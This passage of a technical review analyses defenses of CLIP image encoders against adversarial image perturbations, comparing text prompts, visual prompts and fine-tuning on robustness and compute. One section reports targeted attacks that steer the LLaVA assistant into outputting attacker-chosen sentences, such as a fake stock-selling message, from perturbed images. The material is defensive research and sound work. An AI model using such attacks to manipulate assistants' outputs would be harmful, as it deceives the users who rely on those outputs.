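| Cat at 20° | 5° to 35° | Fails | Safe | −40° to 80° |
| Dog at 60° | 45° to 75° | Safe | Safe | 0° to 120° |
| Dog at 70° | 55° to 85° | Safe | Safe | 10° to 130° |

The formula gives the same result. Moving the dog vector raises the clean margin for the cat at 20° from 0.17 to 0.44. The image vector can shift by at most 0.26 both before and after the move, because an angle of 15° corresponds to a distance of $2\sin 7.5°$. Multiplying this shift by the distance between the class vectors gives 0.26 before the move, which is more than the margin of 0.17, and 0.34 after it, which is less than the margin of 0.44.

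The shift in the boundary helped, not the wider angle between the class vectors. If the cat vector had moved to −20° at the same time, the vectors would be even further apart, but the boundary would be back at 30° and the second cat would be misclassified again.

If attacks can move embeddings by 60°, no boundary can protect both a cat and a dog, because protecting even one cat requires a boundary above 70° and protecting even one dog requires one below 10°. The best a prompt can do is put the boundary above 80°, which classifies every image as a cat and gives 50% accuracy with or without an attack. In this example, prompts can protect all four images only if the shift is below 20°, half the gap between the nearest cat and dog. Protecting all four from larger shifts requires changing the encoder.

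The problem with a 60° shift also affects classifiers that don't use text prompts. If an attacker can move a cat image and a dog image to the same embedding, any classifier that receives only the embedding, even a large neural network on top of the frozen encoder, must give both the same label and so gets one of them wrong.

Embeddings in a ViT-B/32 have 512 dimensions, so text prompts can also change which features the decision boundary depends on. Suppose cats and dogs differ in two features, with cats at 0.3 in both and dogs at −0.3. An attack can change the first feature by up to 0.5 but the second by only 0.1. The attack can push images across a boundary at zero on the first feature, but they stay at least 0.2 away from a boundary at zero on the second, even though the attack moves the embeddings equally far in both cases.

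For small budgets, a formula captures this. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels. An attack can lower the margin by about

$$\varepsilon\,\big\|J(x)^\top (s_y - s_c)\big\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values, for the same reason that PGD follows the sign of the gradient. A text prompt can choose class vectors whose difference $s_y - s_c$ is hard to influence through the pixels. Fine-tuning changes $J$ itself.

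### The best linear head is at least as good as any text prompt

A linear head scores class $k$ as $\langle \phi(x), w_k\rangle + b_k$, and training can set $w_k$ and $b_k$ to anything. With $w_k = s_k$ and $b_k = 0$, it makes the same predictions as a text prompt, because scaling an image embedding to length 1 doesn't change which class scores highest. Every text-prompt classifier is therefore also a linear head. On a given encoder and test set,

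$$\text{best robust accuracy with a text prompt} \;\le\; \text{best robust accuracy with a linear head}.$$

The reverse doesn't hold, because a prompt's class vectors must be outputs of the text encoder, and CLIP scales them all to the same length. When the classes share a prompt, their vectors also can't move independently.

A class-specific prompt with 16 vectors has 8,192 trained numbers per class, but the text encoder turns them into a class vector of 512 numbers. This probably explains why making these prompts longer did not make them more robust.

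When Li and colleagues trained on all the data, class-specific prompts and the linear head were almost equally robust. At 1/255 the prompts were slightly ahead. This shows that training did not find the best head, because copying the prompts' class vectors into the head would have made it just as robust.

The near tie suggests that having to go through the text encoder hurts performance only slightly when there is plenty of data. Both methods could still be well below the limit of what the frozen encoder allows.

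The shared prompt's lead with one image per class must come from easier learning, since the head could have represented the same boundary.

APT may have failed on a standard encoder because attacks move the image embeddings too far, as in the bound's 60° case, or because the text encoder can't produce the right class vectors. The linear head isn't limited to vectors the text encoder can produce, yet it also failed to make standard encoders robust, which makes the first explanation more likely. Training problems could also explain the failures, since neither method is certain to find the best boundary.

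AdvPT's results on a standard encoder appear to be an exception, but Cui and colleagues point out that AdvPT assumes the attacker can't access its prompts. An attack can fail because the attacker doesn't know where the prompts have moved the boundary, even if attacked images can still have embeddings on the wrong side of it.

### Visual prompts change the embeddings

A visual prompt $u$ changes the image embedding to $r_u(x)$, which also changes the set of embeddings an attacker can reach. The prompt can therefore improve robustness by moving the clean embedding further from the decision boundary or by making the embedding less sensitive to the attack.

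When a pixel pattern $u$ is added to an image $x$, the attacker perturbs the original encoder's input around $x + u$ instead of $x$. This helps if the encoder is less sensitive to changes there. Inserted tokens can also change how the encoder responds to the same pixels.

The clearest evidence comes from AdvVP's large visual prompt. It is used with hand-written class texts, so the class vectors stay the same and any change in accuracy must come from the image embeddings. By Zhou and colleagues' figures for ten datasets outside its training data, about 6% of correctly classified images are still classified correctly after an attack with the standard encoder, compared with 54% with this prompt, although the prompt lowers clean accuracy.

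The prompt therefore changed how CLIP represents images, with both good and bad effects. Smaller shifts are a natural explanation for the added robustness, but larger margins on the images that CLIP still classified correctly could also explain it. The prompt also combined a pixel frame with 200 tokens, so the test doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

FAP is harder to interpret because it trains prompts for both encoders. Its gain on a standard encoder could come from better image embeddings, better class vectors, or changes to both that work only together. Text prompts alone fail on standard encoders, which suggests that the visual tokens are essential but doesn't show how much of the gain comes from them.

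Changing the image embeddings with prompt tokens seems to matter less when the encoder is already robust. In the 2026 tests by Chen and colleagues on a TeCoA encoder at 4/255, FAP was only 0.6 points more robust than APT on the training classes, even though APT can't change the image embeddings.

### How does fine-tuning change the image embeddings?

A low FARE loss would show that the shift is small on the training images. The FARE paper's main results don't report the distance between clean and attacked embeddings, but they include two experiments that provide a lot of indirect evidence about it.

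In one experiment, Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make the assistant LLaVA output a sentence of the attacker's choice, such as "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." for a photo of a train. They used six target texts on 25 images each and ran each attack for 10,000 steps. With perturbations of 2/255, all 150 attacks succeeded against the standard encoder and none succeeded against the TeCoA and FARE encoders. With perturbations of 4/255, 3.3% of attacks succeeded against the TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255 and 2.0% against the FARE encoder trained at 2/255. None succeeded against the TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at 4/255.

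The rest of LLaVA was the same in every test, so the difference comes from the image encoder. Attacks could steer the standard encoder's outputs precisely enough to make LLaVA produce a chosen sentence, and fine-tuning the encoder prevented this.

The attacks also carried over between assistants. Images made to fool OpenFlamingo, which uses the same CLIP encoder with a different language model, lowered LLaVA's captioning score on the COCO dataset from about 115 to 25.5 at 4/255. This suggests the attacks work mainly by changing the image representation that both assistants use. When LLaVA had a robust encoder instead, its score on the same images was between 93 and 116.

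Attacks can still move the embeddings after fine-tuning. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA directly while it was using the FARE encoder, its captioning score fell from 102.4 to 40.9 at 4/255, even with the version of the encoder trained at that budget. Making a caption worse takes less control than forcing the model to output a specific one.

FARE's loss uses only the class token, but the patch vectors that LLaVA takes from the second-to-last layer also became more robust, which suggests that fine-tuning changes processing throughout the encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including every token in the loss, but this needed more memory and computation and did not improve the results.

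#### Drift from the original CLIP

Fine-tuning also moves the embeddings of clean images, which researchers have measured more directly. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* analyzes the total change from the original clean embedding to the new attacked one. With $r_0$ for the original encoder and $r$ for the new one, it splits into two parts:

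$$r(z) - r_0(x) = \underbrace{r(z) - r(x)}_{\text{shift caused by the attack}} + \underbrace{r(x) - r_0(x)}_{\text{drift caused by training}}.$$

The paper's measurements on clean images, in which FARE stays much closer to the original than the TeCoA encoder does, cover only the drift.

AGFT's results show that drift doesn't predict robustness well. An encoder could drift far and still resist attacks, or not drift at all and remain as vulnerable as standard CLIP.

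Text prompts could also help by correcting drift. If fine-tuning moves the image embeddings away from the matching texts, a trained prompt could move the class vectors after them. Prompts should then help most on the encoders that have drifted most. But in Chen and colleagues' tests at 4/255, APT added more robustness to the FARE encoder, which drifts less, than to the TeCoA encoder. This is only a rough check, because the drift measurements come from other versions of these encoders, trained at 2/255, but it gives no sign that APT's gains come mainly from correcting drift.

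#### Attention maps

*Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, the paper that introduced TGA-ZSR, offers a more visual kind of evidence. Its maps take three steps:

1. Compute the encoder's vectors for the different parts of the image, before it combines them into a single embedding.
2. Take the inner product of each vector with the text embedding of the correct class.
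3. Arrange the results as a grid, enlarge it to the size of the image and normalize the values.

Bright areas are the parts of an image most similar to the class text. In the paper's examples, attacks move these areas from an animal's head to the background or to another object, or make them disappear. CLIP then mistakes a German shepherd for a rickshaw and a goldfish for a cauliflower.

The text embedding is the same before and after the attack, so the change in the map must come from the image vectors. But some change is inevitable, because an attack can only work by changing what happens inside the encoder. A few examples don't show whether the shift in bright areas causes the mistake or only accompanies it.

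Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, observe that the maps sometimes highlight irrelevant regions on clean images too. Their new version adds information from texts such as "This is not a photo of a dog" to separate the object from the background. In their tests, this raised average robust accuracy by a further 2.4 points.

TGA-ZSR trains the encoder to preserve these maps, which gives a better test of whether they matter. The table shows results as parts of the loss are added one at a time, for a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet and attacked with 100-step PGD.

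| Training loss | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning | 45.0 | 29.5 |
| Also match attacked maps to the original clean maps | 50.0 | 31.7 |
| Also match clean maps to the original clean maps | 56.5 | 42.0 |

Correcting the maps of attacked images, which was the main idea, adds only 2.2 points of robust accuracy. Keeping the maps of clean images unchanged adds 10 points, which is surprising because this term limits drift and doesn't use attacked images. The gain may partly reflect a weakness of PGD. Under AutoAttack, with a smaller weight on the clean-map term, TGA-ZSR scored 30.9% and PMG-AFT scored 30.8%.

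Replacing TGA-ZSR's text-based maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to find important image regions, gave 45.0% clean and 29.5% robust accuracy, no better than ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. Preserving the important regions therefore doesn't seem to be enough, and the benefit of TGA-ZSR depends on comparing image vectors with text.

These maps would be a misleading test of text prompts. A new prompt changes the class embedding in step 2, so the map can change even though every image vector stays the same. To show that a defense has changed the representation, researchers would have to compute the maps with the same text before and after applying the defense.

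### Should clean and attacked embeddings be close together?

FARE's training brings an image's clean and adversarial embeddings together, while FAP's loss favors prompts that push them apart. Both can be compatible with robustness, because CLIP's prediction depends only on how the image embedding compares with the class vectors. An attack that moves the embedding at a right angle to every difference $s_i - s_j$ between class vectors changes all the similarities by the same amount, so the class probabilities don't change.

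The room for such movement depends on the number of classes. The differences between $K$ class vectors span at most $K - 1$ dimensions, so the ten classes of EuroSAT leave at least 503 of the 512 dimensions free. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the differences can span all 512 dimensions, in which case any movement changes at least one comparison.

In practice, matching predictions leaves more freedom than this count implies, because comparisons with unlikely classes barely affect the loss. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* measured how evenly different kinds of matching spread their penalty over the dimensions, using the participation ratio

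$$\frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{d \sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the weight on direction $i$ and $d$ is the number of dimensions. It is 1 if all directions have equal weight and $1/d$ if one direction has all of it. Matching embeddings, as FARE does, gives the maximum of 1. Matching predictions gives a low value, so most of the penalty falls on relatively few directions. FAP has room to separate the embeddings while keeping the predictions similar.

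Those directions may matter for other texts. A shift that doesn't affect the choice between "cat" and "dog" might greatly affect the choice between "striped" and "spotted". FARE avoids this by limiting the shift in every direction, though this may be more protection than necessary for a fixed set of classes.

#### The evidence for separating them

Zhou and colleagues plotted embeddings for Caltech101 and found that some attacked embeddings lie very close to clean ones unless the loss separates them. They take this as a sign that the training attack has become weak, but a robust encoder should also keep the embeddings close. The plots can't distinguish between these explanations. A longer attack aimed at the embedding itself could, because it should still move the embedding far away if the prompts only weakened FAP's 2-step training attack, but not if the encoder had become less sensitive.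 The plots also compare two versions of prompt training with each other, so they don't show what prompts do relative to an unprompted encoder.

The accuracy results don't settle the question either, since the cosine factor's gain is within the variation between runs. Separating the embeddings by absolute differences lowered robust accuracy on the training classes to 30.6%, and squared differences lowered it further. Both measures can grow just because the vectors get longer, which may be why they work less well than the cosine.

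Besides separating the embeddings, FAP's factor changes how much weight the loss puts on robustness. When the cosine between an image's clean and attacked embeddings is 0.9, the factor is 1.9, so removing it nearly halves the weight on robustness for that image unless a larger $\lambda$ compensates. Part of the small gain could come from this extra weight. A cleaner test would keep the factor's value in the loss but prevent training from changing the prompts to reduce it.

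FARE keeps more clean accuracy on other datasets than TeCoA or PMG-AFT, which makes it a strong counterexample to Zhou and colleagues' argument that making outputs similar for clean and attacked images reduces generalization. FARE probably does better because its target is fixed. If a loss only penalizes differences between clean and attacked embeddings, the encoder can minimize it by giving many different images similar embeddings. FARE prevents this by training both the clean and attacked embeddings to match the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image.

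FARE's choice therefore has better support, especially if the encoder has to work with new texts or as part of an assistant, but FAP's approach could still work for a few known classes. When Chen and colleagues trained FAP's prompts on a FARE encoder, the separating loss at least did not destroy the robustness the encoder had gained from FARE.

### Missing measurements of the embeddings

The APT, FAP and FARE papers don't report the average distance between clean and attacked embeddings in their main experiments. For visual prompts, this is the most important gap, because accuracy alone can't show whether a prompt reduces the shift or increases the margin. A useful measurement would compare the same encoder with and without its prompt, under an attack designed to move the embedding as far as possible. For APT, the two results would be identical.

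The FAP paper's main results also don't test its two sets of prompts separately. Using the prompted image encoder with hand-written class texts would show how much of FAP's robustness comes from the image embeddings. Each combination would need its own attack, because images made to fool the full system may be too weak against a system with only one set of prompts.

For text prompts, we don't know how much robustness a better decision boundary could still add. The trained linear heads give only a lower limit. Researchers could roughly estimate the upper limit by looking for pairs of images from different classes that attacks can bring to nearly the same embedding, because no text prompt or linear head could reliably classify both images in such a pair.

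## How much data and computation does each approach need?

Prompt defenses can work with far less training data than adversarial fine-tuning, often a few labeled images per class. They reduce computation per training image much less, because training still includes an adversarial attack on every image. The strongest prompt results also depend on an encoder that has already been trained to be robust.

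### One training step

Each step of a PGD attack runs the image forward through the image encoder and backpropagates the gradient to the pixels, so Li and colleagues count $n$ forward and $n$ backward passes through the encoder for an $n$-step attack. The attack takes the same computation whether training updates a prompt or the encoder's weights.

After the attack, APT's update takes one forward pass through both encoders and one backward pass through the text encoder, whereas fine-tuning needs a backward pass through the image encoder instead.

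For a rough comparison, let one "image pass" be the work of running one image forward through the encoder. Backpropagating to the input takes about one more image pass, and computing the weight gradients takes about another. An attack doesn't need the weight gradients, so an attack of $n$ steps takes $2n$ image passes. The table gives estimates of the work per training image in the image encoder alone.

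| What training changes | Image passes | 2-step attack | 10-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt or linear head | $2n + 1$ | 5 | 21 |
| Visual prompt | $2n + 2$ | 6 | 22 |
| Weights, TeCoA loss | $2n + 3$ | 7 | 23 |
| Weights, FARE | $2n + 4$ | 8 | 24 |
| Weights, PMG-AFT | $2n + 7$ | 11 | 27 |

FARE uses one extra pass to compute the original model's embedding of the clean image. PMG-AFT uses one extra pass for the original model and three more to train on the clean image as well as the adversarial one. Training a text prompt takes 2 fewer passes than fine-tuning with the TeCoA loss, a reduction of 2 out of 7 with a 2-step attack but only 2 out of 23 with a 10-step attack.

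#### The text encoder's share

Even this small saving can disappear, because APT has to run all the class texts through the text encoder again after each update, whereas fine-tuning with the TeCoA loss can compute its text embeddings once.

CLIP pads every text to 77 tokens, and with a ViT-B/32, encoding one class text takes about two-thirds as much work as encoding one image. For 100 classes, the forward and backward passes on the class texts take as much work as about 132 image passes per update. APT uses batches of 32 images, so this is about 4 image passes per image. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it rises to about 41, far more than the attack itself takes.

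Larger batches would spread this computation over more images, and trimming the padding would reduce it. It also matters less with a larger image encoder such as ViT-L/14, where the text computation for ImageNet would equal only about 5 image passes per image.

#### Measured times

Wang and colleagues timed one epoch of training on CIFAR-100. They don't name the hardware in their supplement, so the ratios between the times are more useful than the times themselves.

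| Training | Weights | Visual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 101 s | not tested |
| TeCoA loss | 253 s | 350 s |
| PMG-AFT loss | 377 s | 670 s |

For weight fine-tuning, the measured time ratios are close to those expected from the pass counts if the attack has 2 steps. The TeCoA loss should take 2.3 times as long as clean fine-tuning, and it took 2.5 times as long. PMG-AFT should take 3.7 times as long, and it did. The supplement describes a 10-step attack in training, but with 10 steps the TeCoA loss should have taken more than seven times as long, so the timed runs probably used fewer steps.

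The visual prompts were 38% slower than fine-tuning with the TeCoA loss and 78% slower with the PMG-AFT loss, although they should need slightly fewer passes. Longer inputs are a likely reason. A ViT-B/32 normally processes 50 tokens per image, so adding a 200-token prompt makes each pass about five times as much work.

#### Memory and cached attacks

Freezing the weights saves memory. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tune with AdamW, an optimizer that stores two extra numbers for every weight. Together with the gradient, that is three numbers per weight. At four bytes each, they take up about 1 GB for the 88 million weights of a ViT-B/32 and about 3.6 GB for a ViT-L/14.

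Current hardware can handle these amounts. Li and colleagues focus more on models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, and the same calculation gives 120 GB for a model with 10 billion. The attack needs memory for the encoder's intermediate results no matter which parameters training updates.

Tuning a text prompt can avoid most of the computation needed for attacks only by using the constant attack, which doesn't depend on the current prompt. Its results can be stored and reused, so over 200 epochs each image is attacked once instead of 200 times. But APT trained this way was only slightly more robust than hand-written prompts.

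### Whole training runs

The next table applies the same counts to complete runs on a ViT-B/32. It includes the text encoder's computation and assumes a batch size of 32 images for the prompt methods.

| Run | Starting encoder | Training images | Epochs | Attack steps | Image passes (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, original recipe | Standard | 1.28 million | 10 | 2 | 90 |
| TeCoA, retuned | Standard | 1.28 million | 2 | 10 | 59 |
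| FARE | Standard | 1.28 million | 2 | 10 | 61 |
| FAP, ImageNet, 16 shots | Standard | 16,000 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| APT, ImageNet, 16 shots | Robust | 16,000 | 50 | 3 | 39 |
| APT, ImageNet, 100 shots | Robust | 100,000 | 20 | 3 | 97 |
| APT, 100 other classes, 16 shots | Robust | 1,600 | 200 | 3 | 3.6 |

Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that their two epochs of adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet take about 0.2% of the computation used for CLIP's original training. CLIP trained on 400 million images 32 times, or 12.8 billion images in total. Two epochs of ImageNet are only 0.02% of that, but the 10 attack steps and the update multiply the computation by about 11, which brings it to about 0.2%.

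The original TeCoA recipe needs about 50% more computation than theirs, although they describe the two budgets as the same. The two recipes use the same number of attack steps, but the original makes five times as many updates per image.

By this estimate, training APT's shared prompt on 100 ImageNet images per class takes more computation than making the encoder robust, mostly because of the 1,000 class texts. Trimming the padding could bring it well below the computation needed for the encoder. Li and colleagues used 100 images per class because they lacked the computing power for all of ImageNet, and they also reduced the number of epochs. On other datasets, they trained for 50 epochs with one image per class, 100 with four, and 200 with 16 or more.

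#### FAP's shorter training time

Zhou and colleagues report that their method, FAP, took 0.71 days on one NVIDIA RTX A40 GPU with 16 ImageNet images per class. A large visual prompt took 49.9 days on all of ImageNet and was about as robust on other datasets.

Almost all of this saving comes from using 1.25% of the images. A smaller visual prompt trained on the same 16 images per class took 0.65 days, slightly less than FAP, but was only about half as robust. FAP doesn't process images faster, but it learns more from a small dataset.

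The 49.9 days are also a poor measure of how much computation visual prompts need. Over five epochs, they correspond to about 1.5 training images per second, whereas Wang and colleagues' visual prompt processed about 140 per second on CIFAR-100. The slower prompt's 200 tokens could explain a roughly fivefold difference, and the hardware may explain some of the rest, but an inefficient implementation probably accounts for much of the gap.

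#### Fine-tuning on a few images

Training on a small dataset also makes fine-tuning fast. Zhou and colleagues, who introduced MMCoA, report the time per epoch on subsets of ImageNet. They used NVIDIA A6000 GPUs, with four for ImageNet. MMCoA also attacks the text and trains a second encoder, so training with the TeCoA loss alone should take less time.

| Images per class | Time per epoch | Images per second |
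|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 minutes | 6 |
| 5 | 9 minutes | 9 |
| 50 | 1.15 hours | 12 |
| All (about 1,280) | 2.25 hours | 158 |

The last row doesn't fit the others. At 12 images per second, all of ImageNet would take about 29 hours, not 2.25. A fixed start-up time can't explain the difference, since going from 5 to 50 images per class already added an hour. The paper doesn't explain it either, so the 2.25-hour figure is unreliable for estimating how long a full run takes.

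In the same paper, the researchers fine-tuned the standard encoder on different amounts of ImageNet data with the TeCoA loss, then attacked both image and text on 15 datasets. Average accuracy under attack was 4.6% before fine-tuning and did not change after training on one image per class. It rose to 6.4% with five images per class, 15.0% with 50 and 20.0% with all of ImageNet. Training on 50 images per class, about 4% of ImageNet, therefore gave two-thirds of the full gain.

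The approaches also differ in the labels they need. FARE needs none, and the TeCoA loss uses ImageNet labels, which already exist. APT needs only 1,600 labels for a task with 100 classes and 16 images per class, but someone may have to collect them for a new task.

### One robust encoder for many tasks

APT's small per-task cost leaves out the robust encoder it starts from. As an example, suppose the encoder is a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned with the TeCoA loss for two ImageNet epochs, using a 10-step attack. Each task then has 100 classes with 16 images each, and APT trains for 200 epochs with a 3-step attack and batches of 32. The costs in image passes are

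$$\text{encoder: } 1{,}280{,}000 \times 2 \times 23 \approx 59 \text{ million},$$

$$\text{prompt: } \underbrace{1{,}600 \times 200 \times 7}_{\text{images}} + \underbrace{10{,}000 \times 132}_{\text{class texts}} \approx 3.6 \text{ million}.$$

Training the prompt alone takes about a sixteenth as much computation as training the encoder. For a single task, though, the total for both is 62 million, slightly more than for fine-tuning the encoder and using hand-written prompts. The computation spent on the encoder matters less when many tasks share the encoder. The table also shows the computation needed to fine-tune a separate copy of the robust encoder on each task's images for the same number of epochs.

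| Total image passes (millions) | 1 task | 10 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust encoder, hand-written prompts | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Robust encoder and a text prompt per task | 62 | 94 | 415 |
| Robust encoder, weights fine-tuned again per task | 62 | 88 | 347 |

With 100 tasks, the average computation with prompts falls to about 4 million image passes per task. Fine-tuning the weights again would take slightly less, because it doesn't have to encode new class texts after each update. Computation is therefore a weak reason to prefer text prompts on an encoder of this size. Fine-tuning would take even less computation if it needed fewer than 200 epochs, but no one has compared the accuracy of the two methods on the same few images.

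Users can also download a robust encoder, such as the one Schlarmann and colleagues have published, and train only the prompt. APT therefore needs little data and computation in practice, as long as a published encoder suits the task.

FAP can skip adversarial fine-tuning of the encoder by starting from the standard encoder. With 16 images for each of 100 classes, 10 epochs and a 2-step attack, it needs about 0.2 million image passes, again assuming batches of 32. That is about 0.3% of the computation needed to fine-tune the encoder on ImageNet. This option uses by far the least computation of those compared here, but the result is much less robust than FAP on a robust encoder.

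### Storage

Prompts take much less storage than fine-tuned encoders when one system has to store defenses for many tasks. At four bytes per number, a shared prompt of 16 vectors takes 33 kB, a class-specific prompt for 100 classes takes 3.3 MB, and a ViT-B/32 image encoder takes about 350 MB. Separate fine-tuned encoders for 100 tasks would take about 35 GB, while one encoder and 100 shared prompts would take less than 360 MB.

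Once training ends, a user can run the class texts through the text encoder and keep only the class vectors. For 100 classes, these vectors take up 205 kB, a sixteenth the size of the class-specific prompt, and give exactly the same classification results. A shared prompt is still worth keeping if the user may want to add classes later.

### The cost of each prediction

An adversarially fine-tuned encoder classifies images as fast as the original, because fine-tuning changes only the values of its weights. A fixed text prompt doesn't slow classification either, because the class vectors are computed before any images are classified.

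Adding visual tokens slows every prediction. FAP's two tokens lengthen the input of a ViT-B/32 by 4%, while 200 tokens make it five times as long. The class-specific pixel patterns of Chen, Lorenz and colleagues require a separate pass for each class, so each image takes 100 passes when there are 100 classes.

Tuning a prompt for each test image takes much more computation. *TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) limits tuning to a single update to keep it efficient, but the system still has to encode every altered view of the image before selecting the ones with the most confident predictions for tuning.

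Consider a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32, where TAPT makes 64 views of an image, keeps 6, and tunes prompts in both encoders. Encoding the views takes 64 image passes, computing the gradient for the selected views takes 6, and the final prediction takes 1. With 100 classes, computing the gradient through the class texts and then their new embeddings adds the equivalent of about 132 image passes. The total is about 200 image passes, or about 1,400 with 1,000 classes, compared with one for a fixed prompt.

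These figures are estimates of the arithmetic required. The slowdown in seconds could be considerably smaller because a GPU can process the views in parallel. Processing several test images as a batch with one prompt would also spread the text encoder's computation across them.

TAPT also requires training. It starts from prompts tuned on attacked ImageNet images, and it needs embedding statistics computed in advance with both a robust prompt and an ordinary one.

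Test-time tuning also adds computation to every prediction for as long as the system is in use. At 200 image passes each, about 300,000 predictions take as much computation as fine-tuning the encoder for two epochs on ImageNet. It therefore makes more sense for a system that classifies a few images for each of many tasks than for one that classifies images continuously.
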